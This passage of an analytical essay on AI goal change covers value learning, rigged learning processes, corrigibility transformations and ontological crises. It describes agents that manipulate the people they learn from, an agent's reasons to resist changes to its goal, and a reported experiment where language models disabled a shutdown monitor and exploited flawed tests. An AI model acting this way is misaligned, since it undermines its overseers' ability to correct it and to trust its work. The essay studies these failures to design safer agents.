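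The forum post has a milder case, in which a drone doesn't know whether to deliver your sandwich to your home or your office. The drone rates the two deliveries equally under its present weights, so it sees no benefit in finding out where you are. Dewey's formula avoids this mistake by weighting each candidate goal by the probability it would have in each future.

### Steering what it will learn

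If the agent can influence the later probabilities, using them creates a different problem. Suppose the household robot learns what its owner wants from an order log as reliable as the cups were. The robot has time to make either one cup of tea or three cups of coffee, and each cup of the right drink scores 1.

If the robot only reads the log, it makes tea after an order for tea and coffee after an order for coffee. Its expected score is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 2.7 = 1.35. But suppose the robot can also write in the log, and its learning rule treats its own entries like its owner's. Writing "coffee" raises its probability for coffee to 0.9 and its expected score to 2.7. The probability that its owner wants coffee is still only 0.3, so the expected score by her actual wishes is 0.9.

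The equality test detects the forgery, because the robot's probability for tea is 0.7 and the robot knows it will fall to 0.1 after it writes the entry. If the robot's goal really pointed to its owner's wishes, it would have no reason to forge an entry. It would know that its own entry was no evidence of what she wanted, so its probability would stay at 0.7.

Armstrong calls this kind of manipulation motivated value selection. An agent that learns its values by asking people could do it by asking leading questions, by choosing whom to ask and when, or by not asking at all. In another version of his example, the agent can predict that the answer will be "cake" if it asks, but its learning rule leaves the weights at one half until it hears the answer. It therefore causes three deaths, for an expected score of 1.5, instead of asking and getting 1 for a cake. An agent learning about a fact wouldn't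 need to hear an answer it could already predict.

To prevent this, Armstrong first requires that nothing the agent does can change the probability it expects each candidate to have later. He shows that this isn't enough. Suppose the agent can make either three of one thing or one of the other, where the two things are cakes and deaths. It doesn't yet know which is easier to make, but it will find out before it acts. If it never asks which is right, it will make three of the easier thing, for an expected score of 1.5. If it asks, a reliable source will answer that the harder thing is right. It will then make one of the harder thing, for a score of 1, so it avoids asking.

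Cakes and deaths are equally likely to be the easier thing, so asking leaves the expected probability of each at one half. But if cakes are easier, the agent's probability that cakes are right falls to zero if it asks and stays at one half if it doesn't. Armstrong's full condition therefore requires that asking leave the expected probabilities unchanged given any fact. He admits that he doesn't know how to design an agent that meets this condition, and that it may be too strong to be useful.

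### Asking a parent

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines two related conditions. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the goal the agent learns depends only on facts about its environment, so the agent's actions can reveal the goal but not affect it. A process is unriggable if the agent's actions can't change which goal it expects to learn on average. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced.

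The paper's example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and adopts whichever goal the parent names. The banker's goal is easier to satisfy and gives a reward of 10, compared with 1 for the doctor's. The kind of learning involved depends on what the child believes about the parents.

| What the child believes | Can it make "banker" more likely? | Can its choice of parent affect the answer? | Kind of learning |
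|---|---|---|---|
| Both will say "banker" or both will say "doctor" | No | No | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently | No | Yes | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | Yes | Yes | Riggable |

If the parents agree, the answer is already settled, and the child can learn it by asking either of them. But if the child knows they will give different answers, it chooses its own goal by choosing whom to ask.

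A child that can rig the answer may do things that are bad by both goals. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1, whichever goal it ends up with. The reward for becoming a banker then falls from 10 to 9, and the reward for becoming a doctor falls from 1 to 0. The child still asks her, because it gets 9 by asking her and becoming a banker, but only 1 by asking the father and becoming a doctor.

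In a simulation on a small grid, the agent could also go straight for a banker's money or a doctor's stethoscope without asking anyone. When both parents would have said "doctor", the agent avoided them and took the money. Because it hadn't asked, it gave each goal a probability of one half and scored itself 4.9. By the "doctor" goal, it scored −0.1. For comparison, an agent whose goal was whatever the mother would have said if asked fetched the stethoscope and scored 0.9.

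Unriggable learning can also go badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess-playing agent that will play white and want white to win if a coin lands heads, and play black and want black to win if it lands tails. Before the toss, the agent can swap the two goals without swapping the colours. It does so because it then has to lose the game, which is much easier than winning. Each goal has a probability of one half with or without the swap, so the simple equality holds. The stronger version fails because, if the coin lands heads, the agent is certain to want white to win without the swap and black to win with it.

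Either equality can fail without the agent's final goal having changed. Armstrong and colleagues show that maximizing the reward from any of these learning processes is the same as maximizing one fixed reward function over complete histories. Even the child that rigs the answer has the same objective before and after asking, which includes getting an answer it can easily satisfy. It always ranks "ask the mother, hear 'banker' and become a banker" above "ask the father, hear 'doctor' and become a doctor". Manipulating its parents serves that objective, though they may think it is learning what it ought to want.

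### Pointers to the past and the present

Whether an agent has a reason to manipulate people also depends on whether its goal refers to something they can still change. Suppose the household robot's goal is to bring its owner whichever drink she wanted on 1 January. The robot may have to work this out from an old diary, and may change its mind several times as it reads. But the right drink and the correct ranking of the drinks were both settled on 1 January, so only the robot's beliefs about them can change.

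If the robot's goal is to bring her whatever she wants now, the right drink can change from day to day, but the robot's ranking of combinations of wish and drink stays the same. In both January and July, it ranks "she wants coffee and gets coffee" above "she wants coffee and gets tea". If she switches from wanting tea to wanting coffee in March, the robot will start bringing coffee without any change in its final goal.

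To apply the equality test to a pointer like this, we have to fix the date of the wish. Suppose the robot knows that its owner drinks less tea in summer. In January it gives a probability of 0.7 to her wanting tea today, and 0.2 to her wanting tea on a given day in July. It can already predict that it will probably be less inclined to bring tea on that July day than it is now. We should compare its later probabilities that she wants tea on that day with the 0.2, not with the 0.7, which was for a different day.

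The robot can't change what its owner wanted on 1 January. But if it serves her present wishes, and coffee is easier to make than tea, it has a reason to get her to like coffee. The forum post suggests testing a design by asking whether the agent would gain by pressing a magic button that rewrites people's brains. A robot that serves her present wishes might press the button. One that serves her January wishes would gain nothing by pressing it, but would keep bringing her tea long after she stopped liking it.

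An instruction can refer to the future without giving the agent a reason to manipulate anything. Armstrong and colleagues compare three instructions about a reward function written on paper in an envelope. If the agent must maximize the reward written there an hour ago, it can't influence which reward that is. If it must maximize the reward that will be there in an hour, it can write its own. But if it must maximize the reward that people would have written in the next hour had they never turned it on, writing its own won't help, because what it writes is no evidence of what they would have written.

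They also say that designers who want to rule out rigging have to settle a great deal in advance, including the definitions of terms such as "asking" and "parent", because a learning process that people can modify while it is running will almost certainly be riggable. A pointer may also lose its target if the agent later adopts an ontology in which those terms have no clear meaning.

We can find out which pointer a robot has by telling it that its owner wanted tea on 1 January but wants coffee now. The robot will bring tea if its goal points to the owner's wishes on 1 January, and coffee if it points to the owner's present wishes. Either robot would object if technicians proposed replacing its pointer with the plain goal of serving coffee, because it would then serve coffee even when the pointer led to tea, which is worse by its present goal. A value learner can therefore welcome evidence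 about its goal and still have the usual reason to protect the goal itself.

### When someone overwrites the goal

Some designs aim to remove this reason. Armstrong describes an agent that is indifferent to having its utility function changed from u to v. When the change happens, the agent's score becomes

v − E(v | changed) + E(u | unchanged)

where E(v | changed) is the total of v it expects if the change goes through, and E(u | unchanged) is the total of u it would have expected without the change.

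Suppose a robot wants only to make tea and expects to make 10 cups if nobody changes it. If technicians make it want coffee instead, it expects to make 4 cups of coffee. After the change, its score is the number of cups of coffee, minus 4, plus 10. It expects a score of 10 either way, so it has no reason to block or invite the change. Once changed, it makes as much coffee as it can, because the constants don't affect its choices.

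This robot's final goal really changes. If we gave it back its old beliefs, decision rule and interpretation, it would still prefer making coffee to making tea. Its behavior before the change would also show that it wasn't still learning its goal. Armstrong notes that an indifferent agent will sacrifice anything it may value in the future for a slight gain now. Just before the change, the robot would burn all its coffee beans if the heat helped it make one more cup of tea. A robot that thought its owner might want coffee tomorrow would have a reason to save the beans.

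The indifferent robot also plans as though the change won't happen. If it can make either five cups of tea today or six tomorrow, it waits. By then its goal has changed to making coffee, so it never makes the tea.

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) gives a more general method for building agents that accept new goals. A goal is a reward function and a discount factor, which people can update through designated channels. It is corrigible if the agent's best actions would stay the same even if these updates were guaranteed not to change its goal. An agent with a corrigible goal therefore takes no extra steps to avoid being updated.

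In Hudson's example, an agent must cross a tile to reach a target. The tile may trigger a request to shut down, which counts as an update. A button off the direct route disables these requests. Suppose reaching the target is worth 10, the detour to the button subtracts 2, and the tile triggers a request half the time.

The corrigibility transformation first lets the agent refuse requests without penalty, so it no longer gains anything by going to the button. It then replaces the agent's goal with one that scores each act by its expected value under the original goal if the agent refused all requests. The new goal also adds a small bonus, here 0.1, for accepting requests.

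| Act | Score by the original goal | Score by the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly, refuse requests | 10 | 10 |
| Press the button, refuse requests | 8 | 8 |
| Press the button, accept requests | 8 | 8.1 |
| Go directly, accept requests | 5 | 10.1 |

The new goal has a discount factor of zero, so the agent chooses each act by the score for that act alone and ignores any later scores it would lose. It goes directly to the target and accepts a request if one comes. It gets the bonus for being willing to accept, whether or not anyone sends a request, so it gains nothing by provoking one.

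If people use the channel to install a different goal, the agent's final goal really changes. Under the original goal, accepting requests on the direct route scored only 5, so it wasn't the best choice. Under the new goal, accepting them is the best choice, but only because of the bonus. The bonus gives the agent no reason to think that any particular replacement would be an improvement.

Hudson also defines goal tampering, which covers agents that deliberately change their own goals. The test uses the agent's present goal to value each future in which its goal has changed. If such a future is worth more than the same future with the goal intact, the test lowers its value to match. If this changes which acts are best, the present goal gives the agent an incentive to tamper.

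When the machine that made a promise to Alice can edit only its utility function, adding a term about promises is worth 80 paperclips and leaving the function alone is worth 10. If the edit were also worth only 10, the machine would have no reason to make it, so its goal gives it an incentive to tamper. The household robot that reads the cups doesn't tamper, because the evidence changes only its beliefs. The robot that forges an order isn't tampering with its goal in this sense either, because it changes the log, not its reward function.

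Hudson proves that the transformed goal gives no incentive to tamper. The agent receives its reward after choosing an act but before carrying it out, so any change the act makes to its goal comes too late to affect the reward. The proof assumes that an act has the same effects on the rest of the world whatever the agent's goal is, so it does not cover cases like Alice's, in which someone else responds to the goal.

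Value learners can also accept being switched off, but for a different reason. Hudson cites earlier work on the "off-switch game", in which an agent wants to satisfy a person's utility function but is unsure what that function is. If the person tries to switch the agent off, the attempt is evidence that being switched off is best. We could tell the two designs apart by convincing the agent that somebody pressed the switch by accident. A value learner then has little reason to switch off, while an agent with the transformed goal still accepts the request if it comes through a designated channel.

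Hudson tried the transformation on three language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. The prompt warned that if a monitor caught them planning to do this, it would shut them down before they could submit any code. When the models were free to disable the monitor, they did so 73% of the time on average. When the prompt also described the transformed version of their goal, they disabled it 1% of the time and almost never tried to disguise their reasoning. They still exploited the tests about 92% of the time.

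The researchers in this experiment changed the prompt without overwriting the models' final goals. A model whose final goal was to follow its prompt would have kept that goal throughout. To see whether such a model accepts a real change of goal, we would have to try training it to stop following prompts.

### Letting one's goals drift

Bostrom remarks that people often seem happy to let their final goals drift, and suggests this may often be because they don't know precisely what those goals are. If so, many of them, like the household robot, want their beliefs about their goals to follow the evidence, which is compatible with wanting to keep the goals themselves.

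Suppose a student thinks there is a 60% chance that she cares more about teaching than about practising law, and she arranges to spend a term working in a school. If the term is a way of finding out, she should now expect her probability afterwards to average 60%. But she may expect a term among enthusiastic teachers to raise it to 90% whichever career she really cares about more. In that case, she expects her colleagues to influence her, and choosing the school over a law firm helps determine the answer she gets, as choosing which parent to ask would.

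Bostrom also mentions that people's beliefs about their goals may change to suit how they want to present themselves. A man who joins the board of an opera house might decide that he has always loved opera. His new belief serves his position, so it isn't good evidence of what he values, and his final goal may be the same as before. (He may come to love opera after enough evenings there, but then he has acquired a new goal.)

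London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, model how people work out what they value. In their example, an arborist and a baker both want the same rare orange. At first, each sees a choice between dividing it and fighting over it. After some thought, they realize that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind, so they can divide it in a way that gives both what they want.

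London and Mohseni apply a version of the equality test to values. An agent's present valuation of an option should equal the average valuation it expects to have after thinking more carefully. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5. She thinks there may be two ways to divide it, one worth 8 to her and one worth 2, and that she is equally likely to end up with either if she doesn't think further. The average is 5, so her valuation passes the test. Once she can tell the two divisions apart, she can ask for the one worth 8. London and Mohseni prove that, under broad conditions, pausing to refine one's values has positive expected utility.

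They distinguish this from experiences that transform a person's preferences, because the arborist is only specifying more precisely what she already cares about. That seems right if she would have chosen the seeds whenever she was offered the choice. But sometimes nothing in a person settles how she would rank two options until she thinks about them. The preference she then forms is new, rather than a final goal she already had and has now discovered. By the restoration test, this is a real revision, although it may only fill a gap in her old ranking.

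Bostrom's future parent, who expects to love a child she doesn't yet value, is predicting a change in her final goals rather than learning what they already are. If having the child would only reveal something she already valued, being sure of the result should be enough to convince her today that she values it. But she can be sure that she will love the child and still correctly believe that she doesn't yet.

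## Testing for a goal reinterpreted in a new picture of the world

An agent may also start to pursue something new because it no longer describes the world in the terms its goal uses. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the usual example. An agent that knows only classical physics wants to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and its goal defines temperature by the movement of atoms. It then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not basic or even clearly defined objects. Its new model may not include atoms at all, so the agent can't use its goal to judge how good a state of the world is.

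To keep pursuing its goal, the agent has to translate the goal into the new ontology. This may be easy if the goal concerns the temperature of an ordinary room. In classical physics, a gas's temperature is proportional to the average energy of its atoms' motion, and in quantum physics this is still almost exactly true at room temperature. Near absolute zero, though, atoms keep some energy of motion that cooling can't remove, and the amount varies between substances. An agent that wants its helium and neon to be equally cold then has to decide whether it wants their atoms to have the same average energy of motion or wants a thermometer to show the same reading for both.

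The agent would avoid the problem if its goal concerned only its own sensor readings, because it would still receive those if its theory of the world changed. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent might tamper with the thermometer.

### Mapping new states onto old ones

De Blanc uses simple models with a finite number of states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a signal from its sensors. A model gives the probability of each new state and signal.

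The agent's goal, U, scores only the states of its old model, O₀. To apply U to the new model, O₁, de Blanc looks for a function φ that takes each state of O₁ to a state of O₀, or to several with a probability for each. The agent's new utility function, U∘φ, scores a new state by averaging the scores of the matching old states, weighted by their probabilities.

De Blanc wants φ to depend on how the two models work and not on what anyone has named their states. He also looks for a function in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, and he chooses the pair that best allows each model to stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an act will do, and translates the answer back. The result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold starting from the old model, and the two models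 should predict the same signals. In symbols, φ and φ⁻¹ should minimize

Σₓ [ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) ] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

Here Tˣ is a model's table of probabilities for moves after act x, and A is its table of probabilities for signals. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is infinite if the approximation rules out something that can happen. (The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in each of the last two terms, which makes the matrices impossible to multiply. The version here follows the paper's explanation.)

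De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so U is (0, 0, 0, 1). Then it discovers that the corridor has five places.

The best φ that de Blanc's program found was this.

| | New place 1 | New place 2 | New place 3 | New place 4 | New place 5 |
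|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old place 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old place 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old place 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column shows which old places match a new place. The ends match the ends, and the new middle place is about equally like the two old places between the ends. U gives 1 to old place 4 and 0 to the others, so U∘φ is the bottom row, (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). The agent should walk to the right end, as most of us would expect.

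The match isn't exact. In the new model, an agent that steps right from the middle place always reaches place 4. Going through the old model gives place 4 a probability of only 36%, with 50% for place 5 and 14% for staying in the middle. No φ could remove every error of this kind, because the old corridor can be crossed in three steps and the new one takes four.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. His program searched from ten random starting points, found several solutions that no small adjustment could improve, and kept the best. An agent that searched only once might settle on a worse φ and perhaps a different goal.

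### One step from the right end

De Blanc mentions another possible translation, though he says it stretches plausibility a bit. The agent might stand one step from the right end, because the corridor is longer than it expected. In the old corridor, "the right end" and "three steps from the left end" described the same place. In the new one, the right end is place 5 and three steps from the left end is place 4. The numbers (0, 0, 0, 1) mark the old place as best but don't show which description made it so.

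De Blanc's method rules out matching new place 4 with the old right end. If φ matched them, the old model would predict that the agent sees the right end at place 4. The new model gives that observation zero probability, so the divergence would be infinite.

We can also check a candidate by translating it back into the old terms. *Extension & Universality* (2015), an essay on how models grow, proposes that an agent should accept only those changes of ontology that, projected onto the old ontology, lead to the same best choices. Its example is a statistical model meant to minimize the sum of squared errors. Adding a new variable is an improvement if it reduces that sum. Deciding to minimize the sum plus the new variable's coefficient changes the aim, and may not be an improvement by the old aim.

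De Blanc's φ⁻¹ maps the goal (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) back to the original goal, (0, 0, 0, 1). It maps (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) back to (0, 0, 0.715, 0), which would have sent the agent to the wrong place in the old corridor. If we instead match places by their distance from the left end, (0, 0, 0, 1, 0) maps back to the original goal, and (0, 0, 0, 0, 1) maps back to a goal that scores every old place zero.

The check depends on how we match the two ontologies. De Blanc matches them by how well they predict each other, without using the utility function U. That is a sensible default, but an agent could care a lot about a difference that hardly affects its predictions.

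Commenters in an early online discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, had similar doubts. They thought it was too early to look for an algorithm while so many philosophical questions about ontologies were open, and asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

### Finer detail

Colthurst (2013) makes two criticisms. The smaller one is that an agent shouldn't usually have to construct φ, because the evidence for a new theory tends to come with a mapping. Special relativity, for example, replaced the old rules for combining velocities with new ones, from which physicists could see how the old velocities fitted in.

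Colthurst's larger criticism is that U∘φ may not be what the agent wants. Suppose a robot thinks it lives on a line with ten positions, 0 to 9, and prefers higher ones, so U(x) = x. It then finds that the line has a hundred positions, 0 to 99. If φ divides by ten and rounds down, positions 90 and 99 both score 9, so the robot is indifferent between them, though moving from 89 to 90 gains it one point. Colthurst thinks the robot's utility should rise smoothly, as x/10 does.

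He suggests starting with a ranking of utility functions by how natural they are, with smoothness, symmetry and simplicity counting in their favour. The robot would then pick the most natural one that agrees with the old goal on average. The new positions that used to look like position 9, for instance, should have an average score of 9. (With x/10 the average is 9.45, and every other block is also 0.45 too high, but subtracting a constant doesn't change a goal.)

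A reader replied that de Blanc's φ is probabilistic, so U∘φ is an average and need not jump. This is right, but it doesn't fully answer Colthurst. Suppose the agent in the corridor gets a point for each step to the right, so that U is (0, 1, 2, 3). With de Blanc's φ, the scores for the five places in the new model are about (0, 1, 1.5, 2, 3). Even spacing would give (0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3). Both sets of scores rank the places in the same order, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose the agent must choose between place 4 for certain and a coin toss between places 3 and 5. By de Blanc's scores, the toss is worth 2.25 and place 4 is worth 2, so the agent takes the toss. With even spacing, both are worth 2.25, so it is indifferent.

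Colthurst calls an agent's standards for choosing among utility functions its meta-preferences, and he doesn't think they can all come from mathematics. His example is a robot that is cautious about gambling with resource X and then discovers resource Y. Unless the robot has meta-preferences or learns how far Y can substitute for X, nothing will make it cautious about Y. He sees no predetermined right level of caution, so designers who care about the level have to build it in.

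### Terms that fit two things

Philosophers of science have found the same problem in old theories. Before Newton, people called one thing heavier than another without distinguishing mass from weight. In *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, the philosopher Hartry Field considers an object on the moon that has more mass but less weight than an object on earth. As people before Newton used the word, there is no fact about whether the object on the moon is heavier. If it had both more mass and more weight, it would definitely be heavier. Field adds that Einstein in effect revealed the same problem with "more massive than", which turned out to cover two kinds of mass. In earlier work, Field had described such terms as partially referring to both quantities.

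Suppose a machine with the old concept wants to make the heaviest statue it can. It can make either a 10-kilogram statue on earth or a 30-kilogram statue on the moon, where the statue would weigh about as much as 5 kilograms does on earth.

A definition from *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) lets us see how many translations there are. Let λ̂(s) be the new ontology's list of measurements for a situation s, and λ(s) the old ontology's list. A linear ontology translation is a linear function Ψ for which

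Ψ(λ̂(s)) = λ(s)

in every situation. If the old goal was a weighted sum of the old measurements, then Ψ turns it into a weighted sum of the new ones with the same total.

The machine's new measurements are mass, m, and weight, w, which we can express as the number of kilograms that would weigh the same on earth. On earth, m and w are always equal. So for any number a, the translation

heaviness = a·m + (1 − a)·w

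gives the right answer for everything the machine has ever weighed. The statue on the moon then has a heaviness of 30a + 5(1 − a), or 5 + 25a, and the statue on earth has 10. The machine should go to the moon if a is more than 0.2, and nothing in its old goal or its old records fixes a.

The same can happen to a goal that involves time. Suppose an agent built on Newton's physics wants people to have as many happy years as possible, and then learns that moving clocks run slow. At 60% of the speed of light, someone who lives 80 years by her own clock lives 100 years by clocks on earth. If the agent counts years by earth's clocks, it has a reason to put everyone in a fast ship. If it counts them by each person's own clock and will stop counting on a fixed date on earth, it has a reason to keep everyone still. For everyone who had lived before, the two ways of counting gave the same totals, as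 far as anyone could tell.

How often this happens is open to dispute. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, accepts that definitions in scientific theories are imprecise, since nothing seems to decide which of a theory's assumptions belong in them. But he argues that this imprecision doesn't normally make a term's reference indeterminate. If he is right, many goals will survive a new theory without trouble. The paperclip machine may have several definitions of a paperclip in terms of particles that all pick out the same objects in its warehouse.

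### Whether the choice changes the goal

The reference entry *Ontology identification* discusses a machine that wants as much diamond as possible and at first treats carbon atoms as basic. When it learns about nuclear physics, it seems common sense for it to treat a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons. It then finds carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. The machine has to decide whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count.

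The entry compares fitting a goal to a new ontology with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. People are used to valuing whole human minds. Once we describe minds by their parts, we find animals that have some of those parts but lack others, such as recursive language. Knowing every fact about a chimpanzee's brain doesn't tell us how much to care about the chimpanzee. The entry therefore holds that fitting a goal to a new ontology decides a question about values.

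*A testable approach to AI value alignment* takes the opposite view of a related case. An AI system with the goal of "productivity for humanity" may work out that this goal requires respect for people's autonomy. On this view, the system is only investigating what its goal means, so it hasn't acquired a new final goal.

Each view fits some cases. Restoring the diamond machine's old interpretation gives back its old ranking whichever way it decides about carbon-14, so by the restoration test neither decision is a real revision. But the test can't detect what the decision adds, because the old ontology can't describe an atom with extra neutrons. We also need to ask whether another machine that had the same old goal, knew the same facts and made no mistakes would have to choose the same translation.

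The old goal settles the case of ordinary diamonds. Any translation that left out ordinary carbon would reverse the machine's old ranking of a world full of diamonds above a world without them, so the machine keeps its goal by counting them. For carbon-14, the two machines could decide differently without either making a mistake. They would then have different goals, although they began with the same one, so at least one of them has added something. A machine that also counted graphite, on the grounds that it is carbon too, would really be revising its goal, because the old goal distinguished diamond from graphite by how the atoms were bonded.

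Even where the choice adds something, it isn't a claimed exception, because U doesn't rank the translations that agree on all the old cases, so the machine may choose any of them.

The gap could still leave the machine worse off. Suppose someone offers it fifteen carbon-14 diamonds for ten ordinary ones. If carbon-14 diamonds count, the machine gains five diamonds, and if not, it loses ten. Later someone offers it twelve ordinary diamonds for fifteen carbon-14 ones. That trade loses it three diamonds if carbon-14 ones count and gains it twelve if not. A machine that refuses any trade that might be a loss will refuse both. Accepting both would have left it with two more ordinary diamonds and the same number of carbon-14 ones, which is better whether or not carbon-14 diamonds count.

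In *Decision making under indeterminacy*, Williams asks how to choose when there is no fact of the matter, and lists theory change among the cases where philosophers have appealed to indeterminacy. He models indeterminacy on uncertainty without precise probabilities, and discusses a puzzle about choices over time that Adam Elga raised for this approach. The diamond machine can escape its version of the puzzle by settling whether carbon-14 counts, or by judging the two trades together as one plan. Since a better way of deciding would be enough, as it was for promises and threats, the old goal still gives the machine no reason to adopt a new one.

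### Agents that never leave their first ontology

An agent whose beliefs and goal share one fixed ontology never has to translate its goal into new terms. If it meets observations that don't fit that ontology, it will either become more and more confused or find a way to explain them in its old terms. Its utility function still applies, though perhaps no longer to the things its designers had in mind.

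*Ontology identification* describes an extreme case based on AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every program that might be producing its observations. The version in this case wants diamonds and considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its designers place it in our universe, where it sees the results of quantum experiments. The simplest explanation it can form is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the agent sees. It therefore tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer, and it isn't obvious what that would lead it to do.

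This agent's final goal and its interpretation of that goal haven't changed, though it might seem to an observer to have lost interest in diamonds. According to the entry, it behaves exactly like an agent that believes in quarks and doesn't care what happens in any universe made of them. So we can't tell from behaviour alone whether such an agent has an odd belief or an odd goal.

Translating an agent's goal in advance could let the agent change its ontology safely. De Blanc suggests that programmers could define the goal in one ontology they understand and, before turning the agent on, have it translated automatically into all the others the agent might adopt. The agent would then start with a complete goal, and adopting a new ontology would change only its beliefs, much as new evidence does for an agent learning what its goal points to.

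This requires a list of possible ontologies, and the right one may not be on it. *Ontology identification* considers some ways to find diamonds in a model that nobody has foreseen. The agent could look for whatever has the right structure, such as small things each bound to four others of the same kind, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. If these methods give several answers, the entry favors having the agent ask its programmers over having it aim for a mixture. But the agent also has to find its programmers in the new model. If its goal describes them as made of carbon atoms and it can find only quantum fields, it has the same problem.

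The more recent *Natural Latents* (2025) examines when a concept is sure to carry over. It considers two agents that make the same predictions about what they will observe but explain them by different hidden variables. It proves that one agent can translate its variables into the other's if the variables meet certain conditions, and that small departures from the conditions do little harm. Roughly, a variable should account for everything that separate parts of a system have in common, and we should be able to work out its value from any one part. The temperature of a gas nearly meets both conditions. We can measure it from any fair-sized sample, and once we know it, we can learn little more about one sample from another.

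The theorem helps de Blanc's agent only partly, because it assumes that the two agents already predict the same things. An agent usually changes its ontology because the new one predicts better. Its old goal is also most likely not to cover the cases where the predictions differ, such as matter near absolute zero.

### Making a vague end specific

A goal can be unclear even when the agent's picture of the world hasn't changed. Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, asks whether "maximize paperclips" includes staples, or paperclips only 20 nanometres long, which couldn't hold any paper. Does it include paperclips that nobody can ever use, because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into paperclips? Designers could answer some of these questions beforehand, but he thinks there would always be more.

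So the machine would have to work out the details itself, which raises a difficulty Petersen calls Hume's dilemma. If the machine has a reason to adjust its final goal, the reason must come from some further standard, and that standard looks like its real final goal. If it has no reason, the adjustment is arbitrary and the machine hasn't learned anything. His later paper, *Machines learning values* (2020), again lists this among the main philosophical problems for machines meant to learn their values.

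His solution is specificationism, the view that some practical reasoning consists in making an abstract end more concrete. He cites Aurel Kolnai and David Wiggins as its main sources. *Rational Deliberation of Ends* (1986), a dissertation by Henry Richardson, defends a version that covers even ends we value only for their own sake. Richardson doesn't think it is enough to show that people deliberate about their ends. In *Specifying ends* (2012), he addresses the objection that deliberation might modify an end without being rational.

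Petersen answers that the machine can compare possible specifications by how well they fit with one another and with its beliefs. A goal that both required and prohibited paperclips under 20 nanometres would fail this test, and so would a goal of making paperclips from a material the machine knows doesn't exist. He thinks coherence is substantial enough to guide the machine but too formal to be a goal itself.

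This only partly answers the dilemma. Coherence can rule out a specification that contradicts itself, but "clips that someone could use" and "anything shaped like a clip" are both coherent. If a machine's other beliefs and aims give it no reason to prefer either, two such machines could again choose differently without making a mistake, and the choice would add something to the goal.

Some philosophers doubt that we have vague ends. Tenenbaum and Raffman gave the example of writing a book, where it is vague how good the book must be and how long it may take. *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016) replies that it would be strange to aim at some vague level of "good enough", and that such interests are graded. A writer can prefer a better book to a worse one. But she may also want to finish soon, and even if neither preference is vague, she may have no settled view about how many months a given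 improvement is worth.

Andrew Bacon went further and argued that it is never rational to care about something vague for its own sake. If so, a rational agent's vague ends must stand for precise ones, and in making them specific it would be finding out what it already valued. Spencer (2022) disagrees in *Intrinsically Desiring the Vague*. He thinks Bacon's claim may hold for pain, but that it can be rational to care about truth for its own sake even if truth is vague.

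We don't have to settle this to test a particular agent. The walker from earlier wants a good long walk and settles on a coastal path. If we close the path and she happily walks in the hills, her final goal is still a good long walk, and the path was just the particular walk she had chosen. If she turns down a walk in the hills that she would once have thought just as good, and waits for the path to reopen because she now values walking it for its own sake, she has a new final goal.

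Petersen draws a much larger conclusion from his argument. He says that a machine that seeks coherence will plan for its future selves to share its goal, and that software able to copy and rewrite itself has no sharp boundary between a future self and a descendant. By the same reasoning, the machine should see its designers as predecessors whose aims are relevant to its own. It will realize that they wanted paperclips for holding paper, so it will aim to make useful ones. Because the designers' aims are connected to other people's, it will end up reconciling everyone's goals, which Petersen thinks is plausibly just what ethical reasoning is.

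The weak step in Petersen's argument is from knowing what the designers wanted to giving it weight. A machine may understand why people built it, and see that the line between itself and its makers is blurred, and still give their intentions no weight. It would give them weight only if its goal already referred to them or if it had some standard that favoured them. Petersen himself puts the chance that superintelligent machines will automatically be ethical at about 30%. He also allows that if designers could specify one kind of paperclip exactly, down to the alloy and the size, the machine might have nothing left to work out, in which case his argument wouldn't apply.

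*A testable approach to AI value alignment* suggests an experiment. If the meaning of a goal like "productivity for humanity" settles what it requires, the more intelligent systems are, the more they should agree on ethical conclusions, even if their training data contained no moral information. Agreement would be some evidence that they were discovering what the goal already included. It would be weaker evidence if the systems had similar training, because they might then fill gaps in the goal's meaning in the same way.

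People who build capable AI systems may not manage to give them a fixed utility function. Their systems might instead be as confused about their goals as humans are, and have to work them out by something like philosophical reasoning. Such systems might routinely amend their values, but it would be a mistake to infer that they placed no value on keeping them. A system could fill gaps in its goals for years and still resist any amendment that reversed something it clearly wanted. Learning that its goal came from its designers wouldn't give a system a reason to replace that goal, unless the system already cared where its goals came from.

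## When others respond to the goal itself, or storing it costs too much

A new final goal can change what happens even if the agent acts exactly as before. Somebody may read the goal and react to it, or storing it may use up resources. The redundancy argument, that a new policy usually does as well as a new goal, assumes that neither happens.

### The goal scanner

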